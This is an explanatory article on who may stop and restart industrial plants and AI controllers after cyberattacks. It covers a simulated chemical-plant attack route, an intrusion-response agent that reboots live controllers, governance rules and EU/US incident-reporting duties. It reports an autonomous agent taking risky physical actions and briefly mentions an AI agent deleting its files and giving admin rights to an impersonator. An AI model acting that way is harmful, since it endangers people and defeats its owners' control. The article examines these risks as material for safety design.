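A police officer can stop a robotaxi with a raised hand, and a mistaken stop does little harm. In a chemical plant, the response to an emergency can create a new danger. In October 2026, *Safety Graph*, a study from Colorado State University, described a simulated plant where the prescribed safety response to a fault gave an intruder the access needed to rupture the reactor. A month earlier, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) had described an AI agent that drives intruders out of a plant's network by rebooting equipment, even while that equipment is controlling a physical process, which could endanger people. Both studies support joint approval, a rule that named safety, operations and security staff must agree before certain actions, above all a restart.

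### Three models of one plant

The Colorado researchers used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that engineers use as a standard test for control and fault detection. The Eastman Chemical Company developed it, and it has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser. The researchers linked the simulation to a small network of virtual machines, with an operator's screen, a programmable logic controller (PLC), an engineering workstation, and a firewall between the office and control networks.

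They then combined three kinds of model that safety and security teams usually keep apart:

- An attack graph lists the steps open to an intruder, with the conditions and effects of each. For example, an intruder can log in to a workstation only if it is online, and can then change the programs it manages.
- A fault tree shows how small faults combine into larger ones, such as a failed sensor and a failed protection leading to a rupture.
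- An event tree sets out the prescribed response to a fault, in order, and records whether each step happens.

All three models share a list of true-or-false statements about the plant, such as "the engineering workstation is online", so a step in one model can satisfy a condition in another. A planning program then searched for any sequence of steps that led from an intruder's foothold in the office network to a ruptured reactor.

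With attacks and faults alone, the planner found a way to cause a first fault, a fall in reactor pressure, but no way to rupture the reactor. When the researchers added the safety responses, it found a 19-step route to rupture. In the prescribed six-stage response to a failed pressure sensor, staff check the PLC's program from the engineering workstation after the operator recognises the alarm. The workstation is normally off the network, but the check brings it online, and the intruder can then use it to corrupt the PLC's pressure setting. Further faults follow until the reactor ruptures, although the operator may believe that the plant has recovered.

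| What the model includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks and faults | A first fault, but no route to a rupture |
| Attacks, faults and the full safety response | A 19-step route to a rupture |
| The same, but staff skip the program check | The workstation stays offline and the intruder gains no new access |
| The same, but staff isolate the workstation during the check | The 19-step route fails because the intruder cannot find the workstation |

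Skipping the check would be a poor remedy, because it might reveal that somebody has tampered with the PLC. Isolating the workstation closes the route while still allowing the check to be done.

### How strong the result is

The researchers carried out the planner's route on their test bench, one step at a time. The workstation became reachable when the model predicted, and the simulated pressure rose past its limit. The route therefore works on real software as well as in the model. A real reactor would normally have a mechanical relief valve, so the test does not prove that a real vessel would burst.

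The contrast between the first two rows of the table is weaker than it looks, because in the model the later faults can begin only after the safety response has finished. Without that response, the planner could hardly have found a route to a rupture, whatever the intruder did. The last two rows are better evidence, because the rest of the response still runs and the main change is the intruder's access to the workstation. But the reported test of the isolation remedy showed only that the known route no longer worked, which does not rule out others.

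The study covers one plant, and its intruder uses only known vulnerabilities. The planner determines whether a route exists but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to take it. Not every plant would face this problem. At the Saudi plant that Triton hit, the engineering workstation was already online, so a safety check would have given the intruders no new route. The finding matters most to plants that follow good advice by keeping the workstation disconnected.

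Such plants could test their emergency procedures this way in advance. The Tennessee Eastman model had 32 faults and about 190 response steps, and the planner needed 0.8 seconds. The slowest of the larger test versions took about 27 minutes. Building the model is probably harder than running the planner. The researchers used a language model to extract facts from technical reports, but experts had to check each fact and make the wording consistent across the three models.

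### An AI agent that reboots a live process

Le and Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built an emulated network with two operator stations, an engineering workstation and two PLCs, each controlling a water tank. Every 30 seconds their agent, which cannot see the intruder, receives six counts of data packets, such as the number passing between the workstation and the office network. It then chooses to do nothing or to reset one of the three computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its network address and passwords, which removes the intruder's access.

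The agent estimates the intruder's progress from 500 guesses about the state of the network. If the intruder has taken over the workstation in 350 of them, the agent puts the probability of a takeover at 70 per cent. It updates the guesses as new traffic arrives. Suppose the agent puts the probability that someone is scanning the workstation at 10 per cent, and then records a packet count that is eight times as likely during a scan as otherwise. The probability rises to (0.1 × 8) ÷ (0.1 × 8 + 0.9), or about 47 per cent.

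To learn what attacks look like in the traffic, the researchers ran the network for 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about 14 days, while attacking it in different ways. Measuring how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken roughly 100 million periods, so they assumed that traffic depends only on the intruder's latest action.

The agent was trained by trial and error in a faster simulation to keep a running penalty low. Each period with a tampered tank process adds 10 points, resetting one tank process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12. A simple rule that weighed the 10-point penalty against the 3-point one would reset a tank process once the chance of tampering passed 30 per cent.

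Le and Stadler tested the best version against three types of intruder, including one that avoided recently reset machines. In 20 runs of 50 minutes against each, its penalty score came close to that of an agent trained with a full view of the network, which is impressive for a system that reads six numbers. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how its attacker behaves, and a real intruder may behave differently. Le and Stadler did not study other networks or types of attack. Their penalty score also combines needless resets with missed intrusions, so it does not show how often the agent would interrupt a healthy process.

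The agent creates a physical risk because it ignores the state of the tank. It distinguishes only between a normal process and a tampered one, and the penalty for a reset is always 3 points. If a PLC takes 90 seconds to restart while the inlet valve stays open and adds 200 litres a minute, the tank gains 300 litres. That is harmless if the tank has 1,000 litres of free space, but it overflows if it has only 200. The packet counts could be identical in both cases. The interruption could be far more dangerous if the PLC controlled a reactor's coolant. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints.

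Such an agent might also disrupt a safety check. If staff bring a workstation online in an emergency, the unusual traffic could look like an intrusion, and the agent might reboot the workstation while they are using it. Pogorelec suggests using the same method more modestly, in a console that shows the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. Operators and analysts could then discuss a warning before anyone intervened in the process.

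### What each team cannot see

In both experiments, another team would probably have known the missing fact. A security analyst would have asked who could reach the workstation once it was online, and an operator would have known how full the tank was.

The same gap can be fatal even without an attacker. Perez recounts what happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, when an oil train was parked on a slope, held partly by its air brakes. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. The firefighters dealt correctly with the fire, but they needed advice from somebody who knew what was holding the train.

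Joint approval makes a dangerous restart less likely, but it also makes an emergency stop less reliable. Suppose three people each overlook a danger one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can stop the plant, a dangerous plant keeps running only when all three overlook the danger, or one time in 1,000. If all three must agree to a stop, it keeps running 27 per cent of the time. One person alone would approve a dangerous restart one time in ten, while three people who must all agree would approve it one time in 1,000.

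If half of each approver's mistakes come from a false screen that all three are reading, the three will jointly approve a dangerous restart about one time in 20, only a twofold improvement over a single approver. Each approver therefore needs separate evidence. The operator can have someone read the gauges at the equipment, the safety engineer can compare the safety controllers' program with an offline copy, and the analyst can look for the intruder's route and any remaining access.

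### An asymmetric rule

A workable rule would make stopping easy and restarting hard:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Press a local emergency stop | Anyone who sees a danger |
| Shut down a unit | The qualified operator in charge, alone |
| Cut network links | The person on duty named in a pre-approved plan, once a trigger in the plan occurs |
| Restart equipment or bypass a protection | Safety, operations and security together |

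The first row applies to buttons that stop one machine, whose designer has already worked out the consequences. Some people will misuse these buttons. Perez cites a British train operator that counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. A plant can tolerate a false stop of one pump much more easily than a false shutdown of the whole site, so the decision to shut down the site belongs to an operator.

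American law already supports the second row. According to Perez, the federal process-safety standard assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The worker closest to the danger may have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since October 2017, the state has required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule covers only petroleum refineries.

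An operator with sole authority can still misread the situation. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room, but staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. Operators should therefore have to respond when an employee recommends a shutdown, and record the reason if they refuse.

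The two experiments show that the last row needs a broad definition of a bypass. In the Colorado model, staff only brought a workstation online, without restarting anything or disabling an alarm. But keeping the workstation offline was a protection, so connecting it should count as a bypass. Rebooting a live controller also belongs in the last row, because it is a stop and a restart in one command. The Stockholm agent could recommend a reboot, but it could carry one out only if the three teams had already approved it for a defined state of the process, such as a tank less than half full.

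Restoring a protection should not need joint approval. If an intruder stops the coolant pump of a hot reactor, the operator must be free to start it again at once.

### One incident, minute by minute

The following invented incident shows how the rule applies. At 2 a.m., an AI model is setting the feed to a heat-producing reactor. The reactor normally runs at 8 bar, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) should trip it at 12 bar. An operator, a technician and a shift supervisor are on site, and a safety engineer and a security analyst are on call. An intruder has falsified the pressure reading.

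| Minute | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The screen shows pressure falling to 6 bar, and the AI model increases the feed | Nobody yet |
| 1 | The temperature is rising, which does not fit a falling pressure | The operator switches to the fallback controller and sends the technician to the reactor |
| 3 | The gauge on the reactor shows 10 bar, rising by 0.5 bar a minute | The operator orders a shutdown, with the feed off and the coolant and stirrer on |
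| 4 | The feed pump is still turning | The technician presses its emergency stop |
| 6 | The screen still disagrees with the gauge, which is a trigger in the isolation plan | The supervisor unplugs the outside links and telephones the engineer and the analyst |
| 10 | Pressure peaks at 11 bar and starts to fall | The technician keeps reading the gauge |
| 20 | The emergency procedure calls for a check of the PLC's program | The analyst objects to using the networked workstation, and all three teams agree to connect a clean laptop directly to the PLC |
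| 30 | Security software recommends rebooting the PLC | The operator refuses, because the PLC is still controlling the coolant |
| 75 | The reactor is cool | The analyst copies the logs, and all three teams approve the reboot |
| 240 | The production manager asks for a restart | All three teams review their evidence |

Nobody had to wait for joint approval while the reactor pressure was rising. It was rising fast enough to reach 12 bar in minute 7, and the SIS might have failed to trip if the intruder had also gained access to it. The first joint decision came ten minutes after the pressure started to fall.

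By the four-hour review, the operator has confirmed that a replacement pressure sensor matches the gauge, and the safety engineer has found no changes in the SIS program. But the analyst still does not know how the intruder got in, and so refuses a full restart. The three could agree to a limited restart, with the AI model and all outside links disconnected and the technician checking the gauge every few minutes. The plant would run less efficiently, but the intruder would lose any route that depended on those links. After the first Triton shutdown, by contrast, the Saudi plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

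### Delay, blame, money and absent staff

Joint approval takes time, and an intruder can cross from the office network to the control network in 15 minutes, so isolation follows a plan that the three teams have already approved. Restarts must still wait for approval, and that delay can also do harm. At the small Polish heat plant, a strict rule might have left a town without heat in winter while an analyst looked for the intruders. Plants that provide essential services should therefore agree in advance on a minimum service that they can restart quickly without outside links. Approving that limited restart can take one telephone call, because the three teams will have already settled most of the questions.

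Three people can also sign without any of them checking, because each assumes that the others have. It helps if each approver signs for one specific finding, such as "the SIS program matches the offline copy", and the operator in charge gives the final order. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. An approver who has no time to check, or who cannot refuse, would be in the same position. The company should then remove that signature or give the approver the means to check and the authority to refuse.

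Under commercial pressure, managers may discourage operators from stopping and press the approvers to restart. Even when no manager is present, people tend to carry on. Perez cites aviation research which found that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to break off and try again. So besides written authority to stop, operators need to see that colleagues who stop the plant for a false alarm are not penalised. For restarts, the safety and security approvers should not report to the production manager, and any executive who overrules them should have to do so in writing. A written record will not deter a determined executive, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody objected.

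Few plants can keep all three specialists on site at night, because covering three posts around the clock takes about 15 people. On-call staff are cheaper, but if each answers within half an hour nine times in ten, all three will do so only 73 per cent of the time. With an equally reliable deputy for each, the figure rises to 97 per cent. When someone is still missing, the plant should stay in its safe state if it can do so safely for long enough. A reactor that relies on a backup generator to keep its coolant running may have only a few hours, so the plan should name a substitute approver from another site or from the equipment vendor.

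Approval by telephone also lets an intruder impersonate an approver. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. People make the same kind of mistake, so the supervisor should call approvers back on numbers from a printed list.

### Article 14 and the missing restart rule

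The "stop button" clause in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act supports the easy half of the asymmetric rule, which is stopping. It makes the system's provider responsible for building in the means to stop. Under Article 26, the company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, even when staff are following the instructions. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or give any public authority the power to use the stop function. The Act also does not establish who may restart the system, or on what evidence. If a plant's AI controller counts as high-risk, the company could meet the stop requirement and still let a single supervisor switch the controller back on.

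Other AI rules do not fill the gap. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four mostly provide for suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service.

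The proportion needs careful reading because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary. Perez also excluded laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate an existing activity in which companies now use AI. A chemical plant must follow process-safety law whether or not an AI model runs it. The survey therefore shows a gap in AI law, but it is weaker evidence of how many rules apply to a dangerous machine in total.

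Perez's study of past incidents gives some evidence of how stops fail in practice. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded them independently, and Perez settled the hard cases. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213, about 80 per cent involved no stop. In the other 241, only 32 of the stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, and the rest came from companies, infrastructure providers, courts and regulators.

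In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it, which is a good reason not to add approvals before a stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Among the 64 of these that involved physical harm, the technology was missing in 51. That group is small and mixed, with 15 vehicles and 9 robots but also 18 chatbots, most of which had contributed to self-harm or given harmful medical advice.

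The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five. He also counted a system as not stopped if its owner withdrew it only after the harm was complete. The study did not examine restarts, so it cannot show whether joint approval would prevent harm.

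Aviation has a better-developed practice. Perez describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". Preliminary evidence was enough to stop the fleet, but returning it to service required a software change, new training and a new design review. Even so, the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, two days after China.

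## Reporting the incident: one event under European and American rules

While staff work out whether a restart is safe, someone must also report the incident to the authorities. A single event can be a cyberattack, a chemical accident, a workplace injury, a product flaw and an AI failure at once. Different regulators handle these, and some reporting deadlines pass before anyone knows the cause. A hypothetical incident shows which reports would be due in the European Union and the United States in early December 2026.

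### A chlorine release at a waterworks

A waterworks supplies 20,000 people and stores 12 tonnes of chlorine. An AI controller from a software company calculates the chlorine dose for the water and sends its set points through a network gateway from another manufacturer. A publicly listed company owns the waterworks.

| Tuesday 1 December | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | An intruder tampers with the AI controller, which opens a valve too far, and chlorine gas escapes |
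| 02:03 | The safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the chlorine after about 40 kilograms have escaped, and the operators stop the water supply |
| 04:00 | A hospital admits a worker who breathed the gas |
| 07:00 | Safety, operations and security staff agree to resume supply with manual dosing and the AI controller disconnected |
| 09:00 | A security analyst finds a login to the AI controller that nobody can explain |
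| 16:00 | The analyst establishes that the intruder exploited a flaw in the gateway, and tells its manufacturer and the AI provider |

### The European reports

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) is the European Union's main cybersecurity law for services such as water, energy and transport. Article 23 requires the waterworks to report a significant incident to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority chosen by the country. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others (*Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text). The disruption to the water supply would probably be enough. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three reporting steps, at 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, but notes that member states can vary the details.

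The gateway's manufacturer has its own reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software with digital functions. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that reporting under Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty also covers products sold before the Act applied, which matters in plants where a gateway may stay in service for twenty years.

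The chemical accident falls under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, which covers sites with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine. After a major accident, the operator must inform the authority "as soon as practicable" and update the information if an investigation changes it. Member states must report the most serious accidents to the European Commission. One criterion is a loss of drinking water that lasts more than two hours and totals at least 1,000 person-hours. Here, 20,000 people lose their water for about five hours, which is about 100,000 person-hours.

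EU law leaves the deadlines for reporting workplace injuries to member states. German employers have three days to report an injury that keeps someone off work for more than three days, and French employers have 48 hours to report a workplace accident.

| Who reports | To whom | What starts the deadline | How long it runs | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks (NIS2) | CSIRT or national authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, then one month for a final report | Wednesday 02:03, Friday 02:03, early January |
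| Gateway maker (Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaw) | CSIRT and ENISA | Becoming aware of the exploitation | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | Wednesday 16:00, Friday 16:00, then depends on the fix |
| Gateway maker (Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident) | CSIRT and ENISA | Becoming aware of the incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | Wednesday 16:00, Friday 16:00, early January |
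| Waterworks (Seveso III) | Major-accident authority | The accident | As soon as practicable | Tuesday, before dawn |
| Waterworks (workplace law) | National authority or insurer | Varies by country | Varies by country | Thursday in France, Friday in Germany |
| AI provider (AI Act, Article 73) | Market surveillance authority | Establishing a likely link to the AI system, with an outer limit that runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 15 days at most, 10 for a death or 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably no duty yet |

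The two final-report deadlines for the gateway's maker are easy to confuse. The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu advises companies to list them separately in their response plans, because one depends on whether a fix exists and the other on the earlier notification.

### Why the AI Act probably does not apply yet

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to a person's health and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A five-hour loss of water is serious but reversible, so the worker's injury is more likely to trigger the reporting duty, and the deadline would then be 15 days instead of two. DLA Piper also reports that industry has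 criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, signed in July, did not postpone the article. It did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Until those dates, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. A regulator might argue otherwise, so a cautious provider would send the report anyway.

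Some controllers may stay outside the duty for much longer. The omnibus exempts a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A waterworks could therefore buy this controller in 2029 without Article 73 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, so the duty may apply at some municipal waterworks sooner.

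The omnibus removes robots and other machines from the direct scope of Article 73 and instead requires the Commission to add matching duties to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Preparations for Article 73 are also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the omnibus passed, reports that the Commission had not published its final guidance and that only a few countries had notified it of their contact points. A provider that wanted to report an incident voluntarily might not know where to send the report.

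If the controller used one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, that model's developer would have a separate reporting duty, which already applies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act could therefore require a report from the model's developer but not from the company that connected the model to the chlorine valve.

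### The same release in the United States

American law sets strict deadlines for reporting the chemical release and the injury, but it does not yet require most companies to report the attack. Agencies amend these rules, so companies should check the current text of each one when they write their response plans.

The company must first call the National Response Center, a federal emergency line, as soon as it knows that at least 10 pounds of chlorine have escaped within 24 hours. The 40 kilograms in the example are about 88 pounds. The company must also call state and local emergency planners.

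The Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents but does not issue fines for them. Under a 2020 rule, the operator must report a release within eight hours if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital as an inpatient or causes at least $1 million of damage. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, allows eight hours to report a death and 24 hours to report an inpatient admission. An overnight stay for observation alone doesn't count as an inpatient admission.

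Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its main duties depend on a final rule from CISA, which missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to do so voluntarily. Other federal regulators can still require reports from particular sectors. The largest power-grid operators, for example, have one hour to report certain cyber incidents.

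The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so its 2023 rule requires a listed company to file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. One injury and a morning without water might not be material to a large company.

| Who reports | To whom | What starts the deadline | How long it runs | In the example |
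|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterworks | National Response Center | Knowing that enough chlorine has escaped | Immediately | Tuesday, shortly after 02:03 |
| Waterworks | Chemical Safety Board | The release | 8 hours, or 30 minutes after reporting to the National Response Center if the company passes on its reference number | Tuesday 10:00 |
| Waterworks | OSHA | The hospital admission, or learning of it | 24 hours | Wednesday 04:00 |
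| Waterworks | CISA (CIRCIA) | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Voluntary; Friday 09:00 if the rule applied |
| Listed owner | SEC | Deciding that the incident is material | 4 business days | Wednesday 9 December, if it decides on 3 December |
| Robotaxi company, in a vehicle variant | NHTSA | Learning of a serious crash | 5 days | Five days after it learns of the crash |

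The last row covers a variant in which the intruder tampers with a robotaxi and it injures somebody. NHTSA's standing general order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, from one day to five. The order would not cover an attack that stopped a hundred cars in traffic without a collision. If the manufacturer decides that a safety defect caused the crash, it must also report the defect within five working days.

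### Reporting before the cause is known

A visible event, such as a gas release or a hospital admission, triggers the accident reporting rules, so the company can't delay those reports by arguing about the cause. Cybersecurity reporting rules depend on what the company knows or believes about its computers, which is harder to date.

Under NIS2, a company can report an incident before it knows the cause. The early warning only has to state, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The definition of an incident also covers any event that compromises data or computer-based services, so a faulty software update can count, but a valve failure caused by rust would not. In the example, the chlorine valve opened on a command that no operator had given, so the company has good reason to report before the analyst finds the login at 09:00.

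Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The unexplained login at 09:00 would not show that the gateway was at fault, but the finding at 16:00 would. CIRCIA's standard is reasonable belief, which is stronger than suspicion but weaker than proof.

NIS2 does not define when a company "becomes aware". For breaches of personal data, European data protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. By that test, the waterworks could perhaps count from 09:00, but it would gain only seven hours and might have to defend the choice later, so it is simpler to count from 02:03.

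Large companies also have to decide whose knowledge of an incident counts for reporting deadlines. The night operator knows about the release at 02:03, but the lawyer who sends the reports may not arrive until 08:30, when only about 90 minutes remain to report to the Chemical Safety Board. OSHA's deadline can start when any agent of the employer learns of the hospital admission. The response plan should therefore count every deadline from when the first employee or contractor knows the basic facts, and it should allow the duty supervisor to send the first reports without a lawyer.

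The AI provider has a related problem under Article 73, because the outer limit can run from when the system's user became aware of the incident. In the example, the provider hears about it 14 hours after the operator. If the two-day limit applied, the provider would have lost almost a third of its time. A contract that requires the operator to call the provider within an hour would avoid most of that loss.

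### Operator, machine maker and AI provider

One company's report does not normally fulfill another's duty to report, and each company can give authorities information that the others can't. The waterworks knows who lost water, the gateway maker knows which other customers have gateways with the same flaw, and the AI provider has the records of what the model calculated.

A company may have more than one of these roles. If the waterworks had built the AI controller itself, it would also be the provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, substantially modifying somebody else's high-risk system can also make a company the provider once the high-risk rules apply. If the gateway contained open-source software, the organisation that supports that software might have to report as well. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty covers such organisations when they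 are involved in developing the product.

The AI Act removes some duplicate reporting. For the high-risk uses it lists, a provider already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance explains how the article interacts with reporting duties under other EU laws. Until the final guidance appears, providers will find it hard to tell which rules count as equivalent.

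The three companies should exchange facts early so that their reports don't contradict each other by accident. They don't have to agree about the cause. The gateway maker has an interest in blaming a weak password, and the waterworks has an interest in blaming the gateway, so each report should separate what the company observed from what it concluded.

### Correcting an early report

The early warning can be very short, for example: "At 02:00 a chlorine valve opened on a command that no operator gave. The safety system shut off the chlorine at 02:03. One worker is in hospital. We suspect unauthorised access but have not confirmed it." This report is still accurate if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, because it presents unauthorised access as unconfirmed.

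Suppose the company first estimates from a flow meter that 40 kilograms of chlorine escaped, then on Thursday weighs the containers and calculates that the figure was 65. The correction should give both figures, the reason for the change and the time of the new measurement. It should go to every authority that received the old figure. When five people have sent five forms, a single list of who received which version keeps the company from forgetting one.

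Most of the rules leave room for corrections:

- NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act use the 72-hour notification to update the early warning, and the final report to explain the cause.
- Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.
- The Chemical Safety Board accepts revisions without penalty for 30 days.
- The SEC requires a company to state which required information is still missing and to amend the filing within four business days of determining it.

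This latitude covers only facts the company did not yet have. A company is not protected if it leaves out something its staff already know, as Cruise did when it told NHTSA it had no updates. Whoever signs a report should therefore ask the people who handled the incident whether the report omits anything important.

### Restoring the plant without destroying the evidence

Operators want to wipe compromised computers and restore them from clean copies, but wiping destroys evidence of how the intruder got in. The reset that restarted the small Polish heat plant also erased its controllers' logs. Leaving everything untouched to preserve evidence would also be wrong if a town had no water.

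Making the process safe always takes priority. A computer's working memory can contain an intruder's programs and passwords, and its contents are lost when the power goes off. If a compromised computer can no longer move equipment, staff should unplug its network cable and leave its power on. They can then copy the memory first, followed by the disk and the logs.

Spare equipment removes much of the conflict between preserving evidence and restoring service. Suppose copying the data from the AI server, the gateway and the programmable logic controller (PLC) takes 40 minutes, and restoring the machines takes another two hours. If staff restore the original machines, they have to copy the data first, which leaves 20,000 people without water for 40 minutes longer. If they have spares, they can restore service on those while they copy the data, and lock the originals away.

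Once Article 73 applies, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It does not have to wait for their permission. The limit covers only the provider's investigations, so it does not stop an operator from pressing an emergency stop or disconnecting the model. The wording does not make clear whether an urgent patch counts as an investigation. The safest course is to save the affected version, tell the authority what will change and when, and then install the patch.

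Evidence in an AI system can also be lost without anybody touching the machine. A model that keeps learning from live data will have changed by the time investigators arrive, and a cloud provider may replace the model overnight for all its customers. The provider needs a way to save a copy of the version that was running, along with its settings and recent inputs. It can then patch the other customers' systems immediately.

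Companies also need to keep evidence long enough for investigators to use it. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. CERT Polska published its follow-up analysis of the December 2025 attacks more than seven months after they happened, by which time a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to keep incident data for two years, which is a better target.

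The Triton case showed that intruders may also look for the reports, so staff should write and store them on computers that were never connected to the compromised network.

### Early warnings and accurate reports

An early report mainly helps other people. Suppose 12 other waterworks use the same gateway, and the intruder attacks one every eight hours. If a warning reaches them all after 24 hours, three have already been attacked and nine can still protect themselves. If it takes 72 hours, only three can. A final report a month later, however accurate, would be too late for all 12. The real benefit of reporting early depends on how quickly the CSIRT passes the warning on.

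Reporting may also help the company. Under the NIS2 text reproduced by Springlex (2022), the CSIRT or authority should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible and, if the company asks, advise it on reducing the damage. An authority can also connect a problem at one site with attacks elsewhere, as CERT Polska did for the small heat plant, but only if companies report events they can't yet explain.

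Reporting takes staff time during an emergency. Under the recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the early warning should include only necessary information, and member states should ensure that reporting does not take people away from handling the incident. A four-sentence warning should take less than half an hour. Even if nine out of ten suspicions proved false, a company would spend under five hours on false warnings for every real attack it reported.

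An early report does the most harm when it guesses the cause, so "cause unknown" is more useful than a confident wrong answer. If the waterworks wrongly reports a mechanical failure, the authority may close the file without anyone warning the other 12 sites.

Public disclosure needs more caution, because the intruder can read it. The SEC lets companies omit technical details that would impede their response, and the US Attorney General can delay a filing that would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The case for reporting early is much stronger for confidential reports to a CSIRT or a safety regulator.

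### One reporting point or several

Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Suppose a company must complete six forms with 20 questions each, and 12 of the questions are the same on every form. Entering the shared facts once would reduce the number of answers from 120 to 60.

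As a first step, the EU has manufacturers report under the Cyber Resilience Act through a single platform. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that the notification goes to both the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a wider single entry point for reports under NIS2 and several other laws, but legislators did not fast-track that part of the digital omnibus package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the NIS2 amendments were still under negotiation after the AI part had become law.

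In the United States, many companies asked CISA to align CIRCIA with other federal reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that CISA's public meetings in June offered clues to how it may resolve the main disputes. The government has not yet published the final rule, so it is unclear how much duplication the rule will remove.

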